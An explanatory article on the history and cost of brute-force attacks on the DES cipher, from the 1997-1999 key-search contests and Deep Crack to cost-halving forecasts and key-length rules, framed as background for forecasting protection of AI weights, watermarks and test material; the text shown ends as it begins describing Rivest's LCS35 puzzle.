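# What the DES cracking record can and cannot predict about the protection of AI weights, watermarks and test secrets

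## What was broken in January 1999, and with what?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles digital data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government first issued it in 1977, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), and banks and other businesses around the world adopted it. On 19 January 1999, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and distributed.net together recovered a DES key, 22 hours and 15 minutes after the company RSA Data Security had published a message encrypted with it. The EFF, a civil-liberties organisation in San Francisco, had built a machine for the purpose, and distributed.net is a network of volunteers who lend the idle time of their computers.

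Cryptographers have been estimating the price of such a break since the 1970s, so there is a dated series of costs for defeating one protection that never changed. Some have used it to forecast how long other protections will last. Similar forecasts would be useful to AI developers, who want to keep a model's weights secret (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), put watermarks in its output (statistical signals that a detector can recognise), and hide test material from the models they test. Whether the method works for AI depends partly on what the DES record measured, and the famous number from January 1999 is a poor guide to how hard DES was to break.

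### The key and the search

A cipher uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. With DES, the sender and receiver share one key, which both encrypts and decrypts the message. The procedure is public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key.

A DES key is a string of 56 bits, each either 0 or 1. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^56 of them, or about 72 quadrillion.

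Brute-force search means trying those keys one after another until one works. The searcher needs a way to recognise a correct decryption, and the easiest is to check for a known plaintext, a piece of the original message that the searcher already has. RSA supplied one in its contests by opening each message with a fixed header that everyone knew and keeping only the rest secret, according to the rules that McLellan (1997) passed on to a cryptography mailing list in *DES Challenge II*.

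If the key is random, it is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so on average the search covers half the keys, which is 2^55, or about 36 quadrillion. The expected time is therefore 2^55 divided by the number of keys tested per second, and the worst case is twice that. The time a search actually took can also be corrected for luck. Multiplying it by 50% and dividing by the share of keys covered gives the time a search with average luck would have taken at the same speed.

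### Deep Crack

EFF built its machine, nicknamed Deep Crack, to settle an argument over whether brute force was a practical way to read DES messages. In June 1997 the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the National Security Agency had told a House committee that it was not, citing the thousands of computers and the months that the first public break had taken. EFF replied in *Cracking DES* (1998) that such estimates assumed general-purpose computers. DES runs slowly in software and fast in hardware, so a chip that only tests DES keys easily beats a much more expensive processor.

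EFF's machine has a simple layout, as its principal designer, Kocher, explained in *Breaking DES* (1999). An ordinary Pentium PC controls a set of circuit boards. Each board carries 64 custom chips, and each chip contains 24 identical search units. A unit runs at 40 million clock cycles per second and spends one cycle on each of the 16 rounds of DES, so it tests 2.5 million keys per second, and the whole chip tests 60 million. In the volunteer search, a 200 MHz Pentium tested about 1 million keys per second, according to Curtin and Dolske's *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (1998). One EFF chip was therefore about as fast as 60 desktop PCs of the period.

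Counts of the chips vary. EFF's book has 1,536, while Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project*, a page by Kocher's own company, has "over 1800". The figure in most retellings, about 1,850, fits 29 full boards. For the contest of July 1998 Kocher is specific: 27 boards, 1,728 chips and 37,050 working units, out of 41,472 that those chips should have held. The maker's chips had come back with a flaw that made many units unreliable, and the team decided to accept them anyway and let the PC find and bypass the bad ones. (The chips also ran dangerously hot near full speed, and the finished machine blew circuit breakers at EFF's headquarters.)

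The search units use a simple test to reject nearly all the wrong keys, and leave the PC to find the right one among the rest. A unit decrypts one eight-byte block of ciphertext with a candidate key and checks every byte of the result against a list of permitted values. If the searcher knows only that the message is ordinary text, about 69 of the 256 possible byte values are permitted. A wrong key produces random bytes, so each byte passes about one time in four, and all eight pass about once in 65,536 tries. If all eight pass, the unit tries the same key on a second block, which removes all but about one in 65,536 of the remaining wrong keys. EFF calculates that about 16 million of the 72 quadrillion keys reach the PC, few enough for software to check in a reasonable time. Kocher puts the number at about 65,000 if the searcher knows a whole block of the plaintext, as in RSA's contests.

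The whole project cost under $250,000.

### The four contests

RSA Data Security ran the contests, with a prize of up to $10,000, to show that 56-bit keys were too short.

It opened the first in late January 1997, and a volunteer project called DESCHALL won it on 17 June. A central server handed out blocks of keys over the internet. Each computer worked through its block in spare moments, reported back and asked for another, which is possible because the test of one key does not depend on the test of any other. By the project's own count, in a release that Gering (1997), in *DESCHALL Press Release*, reposted, the volunteers had searched 17.7 quadrillion keys, or 24.6% of the total, and had peaked at about 7 billion keys per second. (Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey that covers all four contests, gives 51.8%. The project's count of actual keys seems the better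 authority.)

Even the length of that search is debatable. The usual figure is 96 days, which fits a start in mid-March, but McLellan reported in a later message that RSA's laboratory counted 140 days from the opening of the contest. The number of computers taking part each day rose from fewer than 1,000 in early April to nearly 14,000 at the peak, so an average speed for the whole period doesn't show how fast the search ran at any particular time.

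The second contest began on 13 January 1998, and distributed.net won it. The announcement of the result, which Trei (1998) forwarded, gives the duration as 39 days, but its start and end times are more than 40 days apart, and EFF later wrote 41. The searchers were unlucky this time and had to test 63.7 quadrillion keys, or 88% of the total, at up to 34 billion per second. The organisers took some pride in that, because nobody could now say that brute force worked only by luck.

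Deep Crack entered the third contest alone. It started at 9:00 a.m. on Monday 13 July 1998 and found the key at 5:03 p.m. on Wednesday, 56 hours later. According to the log in EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it tested 17.9 quadrillion keys, 24.8% of all possible keys, at an average of 88.8 billion per second.

For January 1999 RSA tightened the terms. An entrant had to finish within 56 hours to win anything and within 24 hours to win the full $10,000 (Green, 1999, *New DES contest is about to start*). At its July speed Deep Crack needed about 225 hours to search every key, so on its own it had a one in four chance of finishing within 56 hours and roughly a one in nine chance of finishing within 24. Distributed.net was about as fast. The two joined forces and won the full prize with an hour and three-quarters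 to spare. At the speed they reached together, a full search would have taken 100 hours, so their chance of finishing within 24 hours was about 24%.

The last column below applies the correction for luck to each result.

| Contest won | Searchers | Time taken | Share of keys searched | Average keys per second | Expected time at that speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1997 | DESCHALL volunteers | 96 days | 24.6% | 2.1 billion | 195 days |
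| February 1998 | distributed.net volunteers | 39 days | 88% | 19 billion | 22 days |
| July 1998 | Deep Crack | 56 hours | 24.8% | 89 billion | 113 hours (4.7 days) |
| January 1999 | Deep Crack and distributed.net | 22 hours 15 minutes | 22.2% | 199 billion | 50 hours |

### Whose record it was, and how lucky

Deep Crack did somewhat less than half of the work in the 22-hour search, though retellings often credit it alone. Clayton gives it 89 billion of the average 199 billion keys per second. That 89 matches the machine's July 1998 average to the last printed digit, so it was probably carried over from the earlier contest, not measured during this one. A notice on EFF's website at the time listed Deep Crack at 80 out of 220 (in "mil." keys per second, evidently a slip for billions), which would make its share 36% instead of 45%. Either way, volunteers' computers supplied most of the speed.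 EFF (1999) put their number at nearly 100,000 PCs. The remaining 110 billion keys per second in Clayton's figures come to about 1.1 million per PC, which is what a Pentium of those years could do, so the figures are consistent.

Deep Crack found the winning key, as distributed.net stated in the announcement that Schear (1999) forwarded the same day in *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins*. But the machine was testing 45% of the keys, so it had a 45% chance of finding the right one, and its success adds nothing to the evidence about its speed.

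The same announcement gives the figures needed to work out how lucky the search was. The partners had tested 16.0 quadrillion keys, or 22.2% of the total. Tech Monitor, a trade news site, reported 24%. The lower figure is preferable because it comes with an exact count of keys, and dividing that count by the elapsed time gives the announced average speed. The choice makes little difference to the expected search time, which is 50 hours with the lower figure and 46 with the higher. The peak speed causes more confusion. EFF's press release quotes its co-founder John Gilmore as saying that the team searched more than 240 billion keys every second for nearly 23 hours, which would have covered at least 27% of the keys. The team reached that speed only towards the end, after more volunteers had come online. If the partners had held their peak of 250 billion keys per second throughout, the expected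 time would have been 40 hours.

Three of the four contests ended within the first quarter of the keys. Chance would produce at least three such results about one time in twenty. An early finish in the first contest was a little more likely than this assumes, because several teams were searching and the first to find the key won. These results might make a reader suspect that someone had leaked a hint. The cryptographer Matt Blaze had already raised that possibility, without believing it, in *Better DES challenge update* (Blaze 1997), where he pointed out that RSA couldn't prove it hadn't helped the winner. Under the later rules, the contest software was supposed to destroy the key after using it, but outsiders had to take that on trust too.

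Blaze therefore posed a puzzle to which nobody knew the answer, which was to find a DES key that turns a block of one repeated byte into a block of another repeated byte. Blaze estimated that about 256 solutions should exist, and the only evident way to find one was to search a large part of the key space. Deep Crack found the first before it entered RSA's contest, and Kocher reported a second afterwards. These solutions are better evidence than any contest time that the machine worked as EFF said.

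### Why a forecast needs the expected time

The record times in the table are a poor guide to how long the next search will take, because they depend on how early each key happened to turn up. They understate the improvement between the first two results. Going by the times taken, distributed.net in early 1998 was only two and a half times as fast as DESCHALL. Going by expected times, it was nearly nine times as fast, but its key came near the end of the search. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, noticed this in the foreword to EFF's book and called the second result a greater improvement than it looked. The drop from 39 days to 56 hours, by contrast, overstates the gain from purpose-built hardware. It suggests a seventeenfold increase in speed, when the real increase was a little under fivefold.

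The US standards agency, NIST, made the same correction when it withdrew its support for DES in many applications. NIST (1999) noted that Deep Crack had taken 56 hours but would take twice as long on average, because it had tested only a quarter of the keys. The expected time is 4.7 days at the machine's average speed in the contest, or 4.5 days at the slightly higher speed it had reached by the end. EFF had also designed the machine for an average of 4.5 days. Both figures assume that no faulty unit skips the right key. EFF warned that defects in this first batch of chips could make the machine up to three times slower on some problems.

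An expected time is only an average. Deep Crack alone would have found about one key in ten within 22 hours and taken more than eight days to find another one in ten. But the expected time is a property of the machine, so it can be compared with the machine's price.

The volunteers' results have no such price, because nobody bought the PCs to break DES and the search ran in their idle time. Blaze objected to contests partly because the winner tends to be a crowd of computers badly suited to the job, which makes the search look much harder than it is. The January 1999 record combines that unpriced crowd with a machine whose budget is known, and the key happened to turn up early in the search. Comparing the 22 hours with Deep Crack's $250,000 therefore makes DES look about five times cheaper to break than it was. Kocher expected the performance of such machines per dollar to double about every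 12 months, and at that pace a fivefold error puts a forecast off by more than two years.

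## How did the price of breaking DES fall, and how long did DES stay in use?

Comparing attacks requires both the expected search time and the price of the machine. A machine that needs a week is a better buy than one that needs a day if it costs a tenth as much, because ten of them would cost the same as the faster machine and finish in about 17 hours. Cryptographers therefore multiply the two. *Key Lengths*, a handbook chapter by Lenstra from around 2004, measures attacks in dollar-days, the price of the equipment in dollars times the days it needs for an average search.

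### What a dollar-day measures

The product of price and search time is useful only if it is the same for small and large machines. For key search it nearly is, because keys can be tested independently, so twice as many chips finish in half the time. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1993) designed a search machine down to the individual logic gates and priced it in three sizes. A $100,000 version would take 35 hours on average, a $1 million version 3.5 hours and a $10 million version 21 minutes. All three come to about 146,000 dollar-days.

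Some computations don't split like this. Clayton lists a puzzle called LCS35, designed so that the work has to be done in sequence. A second computer doesn't speed it up, so dollar-days don't measure the cost of solving it.

The unit covers equipment only. Lenstra leaves out the one-off cost of designing the machine, and electricity and staff don't enter into it either. Nor is it the price of a key, since the owner still has the machine afterwards. Dividing by 365 gives the equipment cost per key if the owner runs the machine non-stop for a year and then scraps it, which is about $400 for Wiener's design. (Clayton prints $6.59, about 60 times too low, perhaps because minutes were mistaken for seconds.)

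### The estimates and the machines

The series also includes two more paper designs and one more real machine. Wiener (1997), in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, recalculated the 1993 design for newer chips. Quisquater and Standaert, in *Exhaustive Key Search of the DES*, priced a machine made of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that buyers can configure after purchase instead of ordering a custom batch. Kumar, Paar and colleagues, in *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, describe a machine of 120 FPGAs that they built at two German universities.

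"Paper" in the table means that someone costed a design without building it. Prices are those of the time, with no correction for inflation.

| Year | Design or machine | Paper or built | Equipment price | Expected search time | Dollar-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman | Paper | $20 million | 12 to 24 hours | 10 to 20 million |
| 1980 | Estimate quoted by Lenstra | Paper | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
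| 1993 | Wiener | Paper | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 146,000 |
| 1997 | Wiener, updated | Paper | $1 million | 35 minutes | 24,000 |
| 1998 | Deep Crack | Built | $130,000 to $250,000 | 4.7 days | 0.6 to 1.2 million |
| Late 2003 prices | Quisquater and Standaert | Paper | $12,000 | 1.6 days | 19,000 |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA | Built | under $10,000 | 8.7 days | 87,000 |

Clayton says the 1977 machine would find a key a day, while Quisquater and Standaert give an expected search time of 12 hours. The design had a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, which works out at 10 hours on average, so the lower cost, based on the 12-hour figure, is probably right. Quisquater and Standaert say their own machine "could break DES in about 3 days". At the chip speed they assume, that is the time needed to search every key, so the table halves it to give the average.

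Sources give two prices for Deep Crack because its budget had two parts, materials and labour. EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book, puts the budget at $210,000, with $130,000 for materials and $80,000 for the labour of designing, integrating and testing the machine. Volunteers wrote the control software. EFF later gave $250,000 as an upper limit. Lenstra mistakenly gives $130,000 "including design overhead", though that sum covered only materials. Kumar and colleagues make the opposite mistake and give about $250,000 as the cost of materials.

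The lower price is the fairer comparison with COPACOBANA, whose $10,000 covers materials and manufacture but no design work. The higher price is closer to what an organisation starting from nothing would have had to spend. COPACOBANA's figures are also slightly uncertain. Kumar and colleagues calculated the 8.7 days from the chips' clock rate rather than averaging the times of real searches. Xilinx, which made the chips, donated them, but at the market price of about $50 each they would have cost $6,000, which fits within the stated total.

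### Why the built machines cost more

By the table's figures, breaking DES became more expensive between 1993 and 1998. Deep Crack cost four to eight times as many dollar-days as Wiener's first design and 25 to 50 times as many as his 1997 update.

Deep Crack's chips each tested 60 million keys per second, against 50 million for the chip Wiener designed in 1993, but they cost more once installed in a machine. Wiener's machine works out at about $17 per chip, everything included, and Deep Crack at about $85 in materials for each of the 1,536 chips in EFF's plan. Wiener had assumed a manufacturing run of at least 10,000 chips, and his $1 million machine needed 57,600.

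Wiener also left the development cost of about $500,000 out of his price. That hardly matters for a $10 million machine, but a single $100,000 machine would cost $600,000 with development included. At 35 hours per search, that is 875,000 dollar-days, about the same as Deep Crack. The 1993 estimate was therefore quite accurate, but it reflected the price for a large buyer.

The same thing happened with the FPGA machines. Quisquater and Staandaert priced their chip at $12. Kumar and colleagues, who used the same chip, note that Xilinx offered that price only on orders of more than 250,000, and that small quantities cost about $50 per chip. This price difference accounts for most of the gap between 19,000 and 87,000 dollar-days. A government, unlike a university, could have bought the chips at close to the paper price. EFF assumed that the National Security Agency was already on its fourth or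 fifth generation of DES crackers by 1998. If so, the public price series gives only an upper limit on what the best-equipped attackers were paying.

Paper designs also differ widely for reasons other than the price of chips. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls a first estimate, made after the government published the proposed standard in March 1975, of $650 million for a machine that would break DES in a week. By the time Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1977, they had reduced this to $20 million and a day. For a given speed, the price had fallen more than 200-fold in about two years because they had thought harder about the design. Wiener's 1993 machine was 55 times faster than one Hans Eberle had proposed for the same money in 1992. Wiener attributed this mainly to a cheaper chip and to pipelining, in which the chip works on 16 keys at once, each at a different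 round of DES.

### How fast did the cost halve?

The halving time between two entries is the number of months between them divided by the number of halvings, which is the base-2 logarithm of their cost ratio. From 1980 to 1993 the cost fell by a factor of 686, which is 9.4 halvings in 156 months, or one every 17 months.

Lenstra uses a form of Moore's law (originally an observation about the computing power of chips) in which the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months, the usual figure, and finds that it agrees reasonably well with the DES machines. But the agreement depends heavily on which two designs are compared. The halving time is 40 months if the end point is Eberle's 1992 machine instead of Wiener's, and about 31 months if the end point is Wiener's machine and the starting point is the 1977 estimate of 10 million dollar-days. The 1980 estimate makes progress look fast partly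 because it was ten times higher than the 1977 estimate.

Wiener's two designs are a better-matched pair, since the same engineer costed both by similar methods. The second came about four and a half years after the first and was six times as fast for the same money, which means the price of breaking DES halved about every 21 months. Wiener noted that Moore's law would have predicted a factor of eight. However, the second design was only a quick recalculation of the first. Four copies of the old circuit now fitted in the same area of silicon, and Wiener assumed that they would run one and a half times as fast.

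Deep Crack and COPACOBANA have the advantage of having been built. From 1998 to 2006, the cost of breaking DES halved every 26 months if Deep Crack cost $250,000, or every 34 months if it cost $130,000. This estimate rests on only two machines, and the technology changed from custom chips to FPGAs between them. The halving time also depends heavily on which machines are compared. Clayton lists another 1998 machine, the Transmogrifier 2a, a general-purpose FPGA machine that cost about $60,000 and would have needed 520 days for an average DES search, or 31 million dollar-days. Starting from that machine instead of Deep Crack gives a halving time of 11 months. Deep Crack is the better starting point because a defender has to worry about the cheapest attack available, which the Transmogrifier never was.

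The longest span, from the 1980 estimate to COPACOBANA, gives a halving time of about 31 months, although it compares a paper design with a built machine. If the cost had halved every 18 months from 1980, a DES search would have cost about 600 dollar-days in 2006. A search on COPACOBANA cost more than 140 times that. Correcting for inflation would shorten the halving times somewhat, since a 2006 dollar bought less than a 1980 dollar, but it would not explain so large a difference.

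A halving time of 18 months is therefore towards the fast end of what the DES record supports, and about 30 months fits the whole period better. Over ten years, the faster rate makes an attack 100 times cheaper and the slower rate 16 times cheaper. Someone choosing a key length loses little by assuming the faster rate, since the error only makes the key longer than necessary. But the same assumption could easily put the date when a particular attacker can afford a particular attack several years too early.

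The series is hard to extend to the present. In *Key lengths revisited*, Tezcan (2022) describes a DES search program for graphics cards and finds that an RTX 3070, a consumer card, could try every key in 215 days and would find the right one in half that time on average. Tezcan reports that the card gives better performance for its price than COPACOBANA. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025) lists a speed of about 16 billion keys per second for the faster RTX 4090, which gives an average search of 25 days, but it doesn't give a price. Passware's *Hardware Benchmark* lists the newer RTX 5090 at 1,999, apparently in dollars. At that price, a 25-day search would come to about 50,000 dollar-days for the card alone.

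That is a rough upper limit on today's cost, and it shouldn't go in the table. It would imply that the cost had taken more than 20 years to halve since COPACOBANA, when the main change is in the kind of hardware. A graphics card has to run DES in software. Spending on AI chips doesn't necessarily make DES cheaper to break either. *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a consumer RTX 5090 beat two much more expensive data-centre chips at password hashing, which involves similar repetitive guessing.

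### Precomputed tables

On 15 January 2026, *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* (Losby, 2026) announced that Google's security company Mandiant was releasing data that researchers could use to recover certain DES keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. That is at most 300 dollar-days, compared with 87,000 in 2006. It looks like the next point in the series, because a fall of that size over 20 years gives a halving time of about 29 months.

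The resemblance is a coincidence, because Mandiant's figure is for a search with precomputed tables. Hellman proposed the method in 1980. Someone does roughly the work of a full key search once, in advance, for one fixed plaintext, and stores a compressed record of the results. Each key used to encrypt that plaintext then takes much less work to find. If there are K possible keys, the preparation takes work proportional to K, but each later search needs time and storage proportional only to K to the power of two-thirds.

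For DES, Quisquater and Standaert estimated that the search after the preparation would take about 2^38 operations with typical settings, compared with an average of 2^55 for an ordinary search. They estimated that a single $12 chip could do this search in half an hour with a high chance of success, and that the preparation would take the $12,000 machine less than a week.

Losby's figures cover only the later search, so the $600 doesn't include the cost of making the tables. Losby doesn't state that cost, and Mandiant used Google Cloud's resources to make the tables. The tables also work for only one plaintext, so they don't help break a DES message with different contents.

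Dollar-days are a poor measure of such an attack. Whoever makes the tables pays once, and everyone who downloads them avoids that expense, so the cost per key depends on how many keys people attack. The low price in 2026 is due much more to the method than to cheaper hardware. The method was already public in the year Lenstra made his estimate of 100 million dollar-days, and someone who watched only the price of a fresh search would have missed what the method could do.

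### How long DES stayed in use

DES drew criticism before it became a standard. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the government received many comments on its March 1975 proposal and held two public workshops on it in 1976. It issued DES in January 1977, and Diffie and Hellman published the design of their DES-cracking machine that June. According to Quisquater and Standaert, Diffie and Hellman argued that hardly anyone except an organisation like the National Security Agency could afford such a machine yet, but that DES would be totally insecure by the 1990s.

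DES was still widely used in the 1990s. In a 1998 press release, EFF cited a count by the company Trusted Information Systems, which had found DES in 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products, between a third and a half of the market.

The US government took another seven years to retire DES. In October 1999, nine months after the 22-hour break, it reaffirmed DES for the last time, but preferred Triple DES and allowed ordinary DES only in older systems. Triple DES runs the cipher three times on each block of data, with two or three different keys. Setting all the keys to the same value gives the same result as ordinary DES, so new equipment can still work with old. Wiener had recommended Triple DES in 1993 as a "fairly painless" improvement for people who had already invested in DES.

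In 2001 the government approved a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose keys have at least 128 bits, and in May 2005 it withdrew DES. NIST allowed Triple DES for new encryption until the end of 2023. Hardware had not become nearly cheap enough to force that decision. Tezcan and Leander put the security of Triple DES at 112 bits, so a search takes 2^56 times as much work as for DES. They report that NIST now recommends keys of at least 112 bits, and at least 128 bits for use after 2030.

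DES remained in existing equipment after the standard was withdrawn. When Kumar and colleagues built COPACOBANA, they noted that older products still used DES. Mandiant's 2026 release concerns Net-NTLMv1, an old Windows login protocol that relies on DES. Losby writes that Mandiant's consultants still find the protocol in working networks, though experts have known for more than two decades that it is insecure. Losby blames inertia and the lack of a demonstrated immediate risk, and Mandiant published the tables partly to demonstrate that risk. EFF had built Deep Crack for much the same reason, after Wiener's 1993 schematics failed to make people give up DES, as EFF thought they should have.

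In 1998 Diffie predicted that people would go on using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment, and would convince themselves that it was good enough. The standard was withdrawn almost seven years after Deep Crack's first win, and Mandiant's release came more than 27 years after that win. By then anyone who cared about the price of an attack had had plenty of time to stop using DES, so the price can't explain much about when the remaining users will stop.

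Diffie also pointed out that a great many DES messages might survive on tapes and disks. Changing to a better cipher protects only what people encrypt afterwards. Anyone who kept a copy of a DES message from 1985 can attack it at today's price, whatever price the sender could reasonably have assumed then.

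## How is the DES record turned into a forecast, and did such forecasts come true?

An encryption key has to remain too expensive to find for as long as the message matters, which may be decades. The best-known rule for choosing such a key comes from Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* and is based on DES. Giry and Bulens (2020), whose website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* applies the rule to any year, date it to 1999 and call it the first mathematical approach with concrete parameters.

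### From a price to a key length

Lenstra and Verheul's rule starts by asking users to name the year until which they were willing to trust DES. The default is 1982, because the government issued DES in 1977 and meant to review it every five years. Lenstra later argued that there must have been broad agreement in 1982 that DES was good enough for commercial use, since so many organisations had adopted it. Adoption is weak evidence of this, because people also kept using DES long after EFF had broken it. But the rule only needs a reference point, so someone who thinks DES was good enough until 1990 can use 1990 instead.

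A cipher can be good enough for commercial use even if someone can break it. Lenstra and Verheul tell a story about Wiener, who had just presented the 1993 design for a $1 million DES-cracking machine at a conference. Someone praised the work and offered Wiener a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price.

To put a price on the protection, Lenstra next takes the 1980 estimate of 100 million dollar-days and halves it every 18 months, which gives 40 million dollar-days in 1982. By this standard, a cipher offers adequate protection until the year when a successful attack costs about 40 million dollar-days at that year's prices.

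The rest is arithmetic. Each extra bit doubles the cost of a search and 18 months of progress halve it, so keys have to grow by two bits every three years:

bits needed in year y = 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3

For 2026, the formula gives 56 + 29.3, or about 85 bits. It can also be solved for the year in which a key of a given length stops being adequate. An 80-bit key has 24 more bits than DES, which keep it adequate for 36 years longer, until 2018. A 128-bit key lasts until 2090, but Lenstra thought it would "stretch the imagination" to use the model beyond about 2050. The 2090 date means little more than that cheaper hardware is no reason to worry about 128-bit keys.

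The formula uses only a starting year and a halving time. It doesn't use the figure of 40 million dollar-days, which is fortunate because the 1977 and 1980 estimates differ about tenfold. It assumes that testing a key takes about as long as it does for DES. A cipher that is twice as fast needs one more key bit, though Lenstra considers this correction mostly negligible and likely to give a false impression of precision.

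Lenstra and Verheul's original rule was stricter because they assumed that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, as the US gross national product had been doing, which adds a tenth of a bit per year. They knew that the 18 months was disputed, since some people expected Moore's law to fail by about 2012 and others thought it too pessimistic for large machines. The table compares both versions with the halving time of about 30 months that fits the whole DES record better.

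| Assumption | Bits needed in 2026 | 80 bits last until | 128 bits last until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost halves every 18 months | 85 | 2018 | 2090 |
| Cost halves every 18 months and budgets double every ten years | 90 | 2013 | 2075 |
| Cost halves every 30 months | 74 | 2042 | 2162 |

The halving time matters even more for predicting when a particular attack will become affordable. Suppose an attack costs $1 billion today, so that only a few governments could consider it. It has to become a thousand times cheaper before someone with $1 million can afford it, which takes ten halvings. That is 15 years at 18 months per halving and 25 years at 30 months. A secret that has to last 20 years is safe from the million-dollar attacker at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

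Cryptographers had little reason to find out which rate was right. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. The sensible response to an uncertain forecast was therefore to add plenty of bits.

### What the forecast takes for granted

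The method works for DES because a search for a DES key meets five conditions:

1. The secret is one of a fixed number of possibilities.
2. Every trial costs the same, and the attacker can tell at once whether it has worked.
3. The work splits across machines.
4. There is no shortcut, that is, no attack that needs less work than trying the keys.
5. The defender can't change the target once the attacker has a copy of it.

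A key can have far fewer possible values than its length suggests. Kumar and colleagues discuss electronic passports that protect their data with Triple DES, using keys derived from details printed in the document, such as its serial number and the holder's date of birth. In the Netherlands, those details amounted to only about 35 bits. The formula gives protection until 2066 for the full 112 bits of Triple DES, but only until 1950 for 35 bits.

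It is harder to establish that a cipher has no shortcut, because no test can prove it. Blaze and colleagues assumed it throughout their report, but warned that cryptographers consider this a "rash assumption" and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as brute force alone requires. People also don't discover shortcuts at a steady rate that could be extrapolated. Lenstra suggests that Moore's law may be partly self-fulfilling, because it influences the improvements that chip makers work towards, but nothing similar controls how fast people find better attacks.

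A shortcut can also come from the way a system uses a cipher. Lenstra and Verheul describe networks that accepted passwords of 14 characters but encrypted them in two halves of seven, so an attacker could search for each half separately. If the characters are random letters and digits, the split reduces the work from about 2^83 trials to about 2^43.

Diffie's warning about old tapes and disks shows how the condition about the target works against the defender. The condition also makes forecasting easier, because the forecaster can ignore anything the defender does later.

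Even when all five conditions hold, the formula gives only the latest date until which a system could stay secure. Lenstra and Verheul write that nearly all the failures they had seen came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords rather than short keys.

### How the forecasts about DES turned out

The 1996 report by Blaze and colleagues is a good test of such forecasts because it gave prices, search times and a date. It came out of a one-day meeting in Chicago in November 1995, and its seven authors included Diffie, Wiener and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher. They estimated what several kinds of attacker could do, from a hacker with no budget to an intelligence agency with $300 million.

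They calculated that $10,000 would buy 25 FPGAs, a type of configurable chip, which would take an average of 556 days to find a DES key. They predicted that in ten years the same sum would find one in less than a week. Halving the time every 18 months gives five and a half days. COPACOBANA, built with FPGAs in 2006 for just under $10,000, needed 8.7 days, which is very close for a ten-year forecast.

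The starting figure may have been wrong, though. Clayton thinks the report was too optimistic about the FPGAs of 1996, and cites a study by Ian Goldberg and David Wagner in which $45,000 worth of chips would find one key a year. That is about three times the report's figure in dollar-days. If Goldberg and Wagner were right, the cost of an FPGA search halved about every 16 months over the next decade, and this slightly faster progress made up for most of the initial error. Clayton adds that the error changes the required key length by only a couple of bits.

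The estimate for custom chips was much less accurate. Blaze and colleagues thought that a company with $300,000 could design a chip that would find a DES key in three hours on average, or 37,500 dollar-days. Two and a half years later, Deep Crack cost 16 to 31 times as much by the same measure, depending on whether its price includes labour. By the report's own rule, the cost should have fallen by a factor of three over that time.

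Much of the gap comes from the chip. Blaze and colleagues assumed a $10 chip that tested 200 million keys per second, more than three times as fast as Deep Crack's. Like Wiener, they assumed the price a large buyer would pay, but the company in their example had a total budget smaller than the $500,000 that Wiener allowed for development alone.

Lenstra and Verheul ran into the same problem when they checked their rule. Starting from the 1980 estimate, they calculated that a $1 million machine should take six hours in 1993, reasonably close to the three and a half hours of Wiener's design. For 1998 they calculated that a $130,000 machine should take 4.6 hours, about 24 times faster than Deep Crack was. They explained the gap by saying that Deep Crack was a small project, for which doubling the budget would have quadrupled the performance, and they kept the 18-month doubling time in their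 rule.

COPACOBANA provides a later check on the key lengths themselves. Lenstra's formula gives 72 bits for 2006. At COPACOBANA's price per trial, a search for a 72-bit key would have cost 5.7 billion dollar-days, over 140 times the standard of 40 million. A 65-bit key would have met the standard, or a 67-bit key at the bulk chip prices that Quisquater and Standaert used. After 24 years, the formula therefore overestimated the required key length by five to seven bits.

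This is a success for choosing keys, because Lenstra and Verheul wanted lower bounds that were safe to follow and deliberately underestimated the attacker's work in most cases. It is much less impressive as a forecast of prices, because a gap of five to seven bits equals 7.5 to 10.5 years at the formula's own rate.

After Deep Crack's win, John Gilmore of EFF made a more casual prediction in *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998), a press release for the book. He said that in five years "some teenager may well build a DES Cracker" for a school science fair. If costs halved every 18 months, the $130,000 of materials would have cost about $13,000 after five years. That is expensive for a science fair, but a machine a tenth of the size would have cost about $1,300 and taken ten times as long, or about seven weeks. Gilmore was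 roughly right about the cost, but probably no teenager built such a machine in that time. The nearest thing that Kumar and colleagues mention is a low-cost attack on a DES-based protocol, which two researchers carried out with an off-the-shelf FPGA board and published in 2002.

### The puzzle that was meant to last 35 years

The DES forecasts mostly erred on the side of caution, because attacks took longer to become cheap than the trend implied. Rivest's forecast for his LCS35 puzzle erred the other way, and the puzzle was solved sooner than he expected. He set it in April 1999, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and meant it to last about 35 years. The solution would unlock a time capsule.

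The puzzle starts with the number 2. The solver squares it, divides by a large published number, keeps the remainder, and repeats this about 80 trillion times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Rivest knew the two prime factors of the published number and could use them to compute the answer quickly. Nobody else was supposed to be able to skip the squarings.

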